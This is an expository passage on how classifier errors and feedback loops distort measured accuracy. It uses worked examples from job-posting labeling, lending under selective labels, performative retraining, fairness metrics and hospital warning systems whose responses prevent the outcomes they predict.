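Suppose 100 of 1,000 jobs are remote and pay an average of $115,000, while the other 900 pay an average of $100,000. A model correctly labels 50 of the remote jobs, misses the other 50 and produces no false positives. If the misses are random, the measured pay gap is about $14,200, close to the true $15,000. If the jobs it misses pay $119,000 on average and those it finds pay $111,000, the measured gap is $10,000. In both cases, checking the jobs labeled remote would reveal no mistakes.

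*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found this pattern in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. A language model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay advantage of remote work was about 9% before correction and 15% after. Choosing the same number of misses at random removed two-thirds of the bias.

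More postings would not have helped. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and the uncorrected 95% interval excluded the true value in all of them.

The employers' entries, which served as the benchmark, were sometimes wrong. When the model labeled a job as remote and the employer's entry did not match, the text of the posting supported the model's label 86% of the time. An evaluator who trusted the employer's entry would have counted these correct labels as false positives.

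To account for labeling errors, Farahat checks random samples of both the job postings labeled remote and the rest, then applies Angelopoulos and colleagues' correction within groups of similar postings. A language model reviewed the sampled postings first and could have made the same mistakes as the model that labeled them, though Farahat made or reconciled every final decision.

People checking whether a job posting is remote should not see the salary. When a person could see it, their judgments tracked pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden. Farahat calls this difference suggestive but not conclusive. If the difference is real, showing the salary during an audit would introduce the same kind of error the audit was meant to correct.

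## Classifiers that change which outcomes are seen

The methods so far treat a classifier's test data as fixed. Once a lender or hospital uses a classifier, the resulting decisions determine which outcomes are seen next and sometimes change the outcomes themselves. For example, acting on a correct medical warning can prevent the illness and make the warning look false.

### How a mistaken refusal lasts

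Suppose a bank gains $200 when a borrower repays and loses $800 when one defaults, so it breaks even if 80% repay. Applicants from each of two towns repay 90% of the time. In the first town the bank has made 1,000 loans, and 900 borrowers repaid. In the second it has made 20, and by bad luck only 15 borrowers repaid. The bank's software estimates repayment rates of 90% and 75%, so the bank approves everyone from the first town and nobody from the second.

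If each town sends 1,000 applicants a year, the bank will have 11,000 records from the first town after ten years and still only 20 from the second. The estimate for the second town stays at 75% however often the bank retrains the software. Every year the bank refuses 900 people who would have repaid and forgoes $100,000. It can't detect this from its records, because 10% of approved borrowers default, as the software predicts.

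The bank would discover and correct the opposite mistake. If the second town's true repayment rate were 70% but its first 20 borrowers had by chance repaid at a higher rate, the bank would approve its applicants and see about 300 defaults within a year.

### Lending in order to learn

Exploration means approving some doubtful cases to learn how they turn out, so that later decisions can be more profitable. Random loans, covered earlier, can also reveal these outcomes, but they mainly serve to measure errors.

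Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, worked out how much exploration is worthwhile. In the simplest case, where all applicants look alike, the best policy is to keep lending while the repayment rate so far is above a threshold. The threshold starts below the break-even rate and rises toward it as outcomes accumulate.

The second town shows why. In Wei's model, 15 repayments out of 20 leave about a one-in-three chance that the true repayment rate is above 80%. A trial of 100 more loans would cost the bank an expected $5,000. If the trial settled whether the rate was high enough, the bank could use the answer to decide whether to keep lending to the town. That would be worth an average of about $16 per later applicant, so the bank would recover the cost of the trial after about 300 applicants. If 750 of 1,000 borrowers had repaid, the average would still be 75%, but the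 chance of a true rate above 80% would be less than one in 10,000, and the bank would have almost nothing to gain from a trial.

An earlier version, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020), shows that if a bank values early profits more than later ones, even the best policy will sometimes refuse a creditworthy group forever. Once the bank stops lending, it sees no new outcomes that could change its decision, so it never starts again. For a bank that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, Wei proves that the best policies always give applicants some chance of approval.

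Wei extends the method to applicants of different types by running a separate policy for each type or, when there are too many types, by using a classifier's estimates. The 2019 paper *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* shows the harm of never exploring. In its lending example, data a lender collected under a very strict threshold produced useless rules.

### Retraining on approved cases

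Many organizations retrain their models regularly, partly because people respond to the decisions. Researchers call a prediction performative if using it changes the population it describes, as when a loan helps a borrower build a better credit score. If every outcome is visible and the population's response is mild enough, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that best fits the population that results from using it.

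*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this guarantee fails if the lender sees outcomes only for people it approves. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay. The scoring formula has one adjustable number, which can be zero or more. Raising it increases the scores of 10% of applicants and lowers those of the other 90%. The best setting is zero, which approves everyone. At any higher setting, the lender approves only the 10%, sees all of them repay, and raises the number as far as it can at the next retraining. The other 90% are still refused, now with even lower scores. This failure does not depend on applicants changing their behavior.

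Their remedy adds the refused applicants back with a pessimistic estimate of the model's error on them. It limits the possible repayment rates by assuming that people with similar features repay at similar rates. In a simulation based on American credit scores, with 400 rounds of retraining, the limits for refused applicants narrowed to an average of 16% to 24%. Of the methods they tried, this one produced the model closest to one trained on all outcomes. Adding data from earlier rounds barely improved on training with approved applicants alone, and a doubly robust method failed, possibly because a strict cutoff gave some applicants no chance of approval.

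The method requires a value for how quickly repayment can change as features change, and data on approved applicants can't establish that value for the rest. The main experiments supplied the correct value. Performance hardly changed when the value was wrong by up to 50%, but this result comes from one simulated market. A stable model may also be far from the best one available.

### Fairness among refused applicants

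The same gap can hide unfair treatment. One common fairness standard requires a lender to refuse the same share of good borrowers in each group, so that the groups have equal false positive rates. Suppose it refuses 10% of good borrowers in one group and 50% in the other. An analyst who looks only at approved applicants will calculate a rate of zero for both groups, because the lender refused none of them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the difference between groups measured this way is always zero, whatever the true difference.

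Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can also create a false gap between groups, even when the predictions are equally bad for both. Suppose the predictions understate repayment by 20 percentage points among refused applicants in each group. If the lender refuses 10% of one group and 60% of the other, the estimated repayment rate will be 2 points too low for the first group and 12 points too low for the second, which creates a false gap of 10 points.

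The paper's algorithm, SELLF, trains a lending policy and a predictor together. It penalizes policies whose refused applicants differ greatly from anyone the lender has ever approved, which pushes the lender to approve unfamiliar kinds of applicants. In simulated lending, the gap between groups in the share of good borrowers approved averaged 3 percentage points under SELLF, compared with 30 to 41 under methods that used only approved applicants. This fairness cost the lender more than half of its profit. It started with 1,000 units of money and ended with 1,246 under SELLF, compared with about 1,630 under the other methods.

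The theory requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval. A version of SELLF that broke this rule by refusing anyone whose chance was below 25% still kept the lending gap to 5 points. In a simulation of school admissions, no method reached the 5-point target, even one given all the outcomes. The starting populations in all three test environments came from real data, but the rules for how people change were simple and invented.

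### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

The outcome is missing when a lender refuses an applicant, whereas a hospital often records the patient's outcome, but that outcome reflects what doctors did about a model's warning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate if nobody responded, and a model warns about 200 of the 1,000. Staff respond to the warnings and prevent half of the deteriorations among those 200.

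| | Without a response | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate after a warning (200 patients) | 80 | 40 |
| Deteriorate without a warning (800 patients) | 20 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 17% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 80% |

The model is as good as before, but every measured error rate is worse. If staff had prevented all 80, the false discovery rate and the miss rate would both appear to be 100%. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that hospitals may abandon useful models for this reason.

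Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied a warning system at Kaiser Permanente, a California health-care organization. The study compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same threshold but the system was not yet in operation. After adjustment for illness and other differences, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with a response (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). An evaluator who counted an alert as correct only if the patient died would have found the same alerts less accurate when staff responded to them, because the responses prevented some deaths.

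The hospitals adopted the system in stages, mostly in an order chosen for practical reasons, so some of the difference may have other causes. A response can also make a false alarm look true, because the model predicted death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and doctors could respond to an alert by moving the patient there. Here, though, the share of patients admitted to intensive care was lower with a response (17.7%) than without (20.9%).

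### Recovering the accuracy of a model in use

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct the error rates by estimating how many outcomes the response prevented. If the model affects treatment only through its warnings, the 20 deteriorations among the other patients are unaffected. Then

miss rate = deteriorations without a warning / (all recorded deteriorations + deteriorations prevented)

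Suppose the warnings led staff to treat 160 more patients, and treatment lowered their risk by 25 percentage points. Treatment then prevented 40 deteriorations, and the calculation gives the correct miss rate of 20 / (60 + 40), or 20%. If the analyst wrongly put the effect of treatment at 15 points, the estimate would be 20 / (60 + 24), or 24%. The correction worked well in simulations, but in practice it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients could bias.

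A hospital can avoid this problem by withholding the warnings, or the treatment they trigger, from a random group of patients. But Ansari and colleagues point out that this may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the model. Small groups also give imprecise results. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) therefore use the treated patients as well, reweighting them to resemble patients who would or wouldn't have fallen ill without treatment. Averaging a model's performance across the two groups can select the wrong model, because a model that is good at finding the patients treatment helps is marked wrong when those patients stay well. In the researchers' tests, the reweighted estimate picked the better model more often than an estimate from untreated patients alone.

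### Retraining on successful treatment

Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced can lead doctors to stop treating people who need treatment. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which predicts the risk of heart disease and stroke over 10 years and can lead doctors to prescribe statins. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a risk above 10%, and treatment lowers one group's risk from 12% to 9%. A model retrained on these patients will predict 9%, and doctors will stop treating similar people, whose risk will return to 12%.

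In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such a cycle with intensive care records. When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, a single retraining cut the model's specificity from 44% to 27%. The simulation also assumed that up to 1% of the patients whom the model correctly cleared died of neglect, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop. Leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a warning did not fully restore the model's performance. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

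### When harm makes a model look better

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true, as when doctors withdraw life support from patients they expect to die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with the best predicted survival. The paper's example has no numbers, so the ones here are made up for illustration. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of 100 with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without.

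If the hospital stops treating the second group, 20 more patients die within six months, but the model's ranking score rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the groups. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple case with two kinds of patients, that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes. Stable accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model helps patients. That requires comparing their health with and without the model.

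### Monitoring before outcomes arrive

If defaults take years to appear, a lender can use an early proxy, such as missed payments in the first three months, which works like a very short performance window. Proxies can mislead if the lender changes how it treats late borrowers. For example, reminder calls might reduce early missed payments without preventing many defaults.

Another option is to watch for drift, a change over time in the model's inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. Changes in the inputs are visible at once. The lender can also estimate the error rate from the model's predictions if they are calibrated, meaning that among loans with a predicted risk of 5%, about 5% default. If the lender approves 1,000 loans, every default among them is an error, so the sum of their predicted risks is the expected number of errors.

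| | Loans at 5% predicted risk | Loans at 30% predicted risk | Estimated defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 800 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Riskier applicants | 500 | 500 | 175 | 175 |
| Recession doubles every risk | 800 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

In the second row, the method detects the higher error rate before anyone defaults, but in the third it misses half of the defaults. The applicants look the same as before, so monitoring the inputs would not reveal the problem either. Only outcomes, or an early proxy for them, can show that the relation between features and default has changed.

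The choice of accuracy measure matters even when outcomes arrive quickly. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the following six years. Its ranking score, which isn't affected by whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, was 0.860 in training and 0.875 later, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised the ranking score to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further gain.

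Doctors' actions can also change a classifier's inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examined records from BEACON, a hospital model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. Risk scores fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as laboratory results went out of date, because the model partly used recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor could mistake the falling score for recovery and order even fewer tests.

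### What regulators require

Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that American and European medical regulators stress continued monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. Balcarcel and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, doesn't require researchers to explain how treatment prompted by a model might affect the model's measured accuracy. Without such an explanation, a hospital that sees accuracy fall can't tell whether the model is failing or the treatment is working.

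Credit rules are more specific. European capital rules require banks that use their own default models to compare predicted and actual default rates in each risk grade and to investigate large differences. But this comparison covers only people who received loans, so the bank that refused everyone from the second town would pass.
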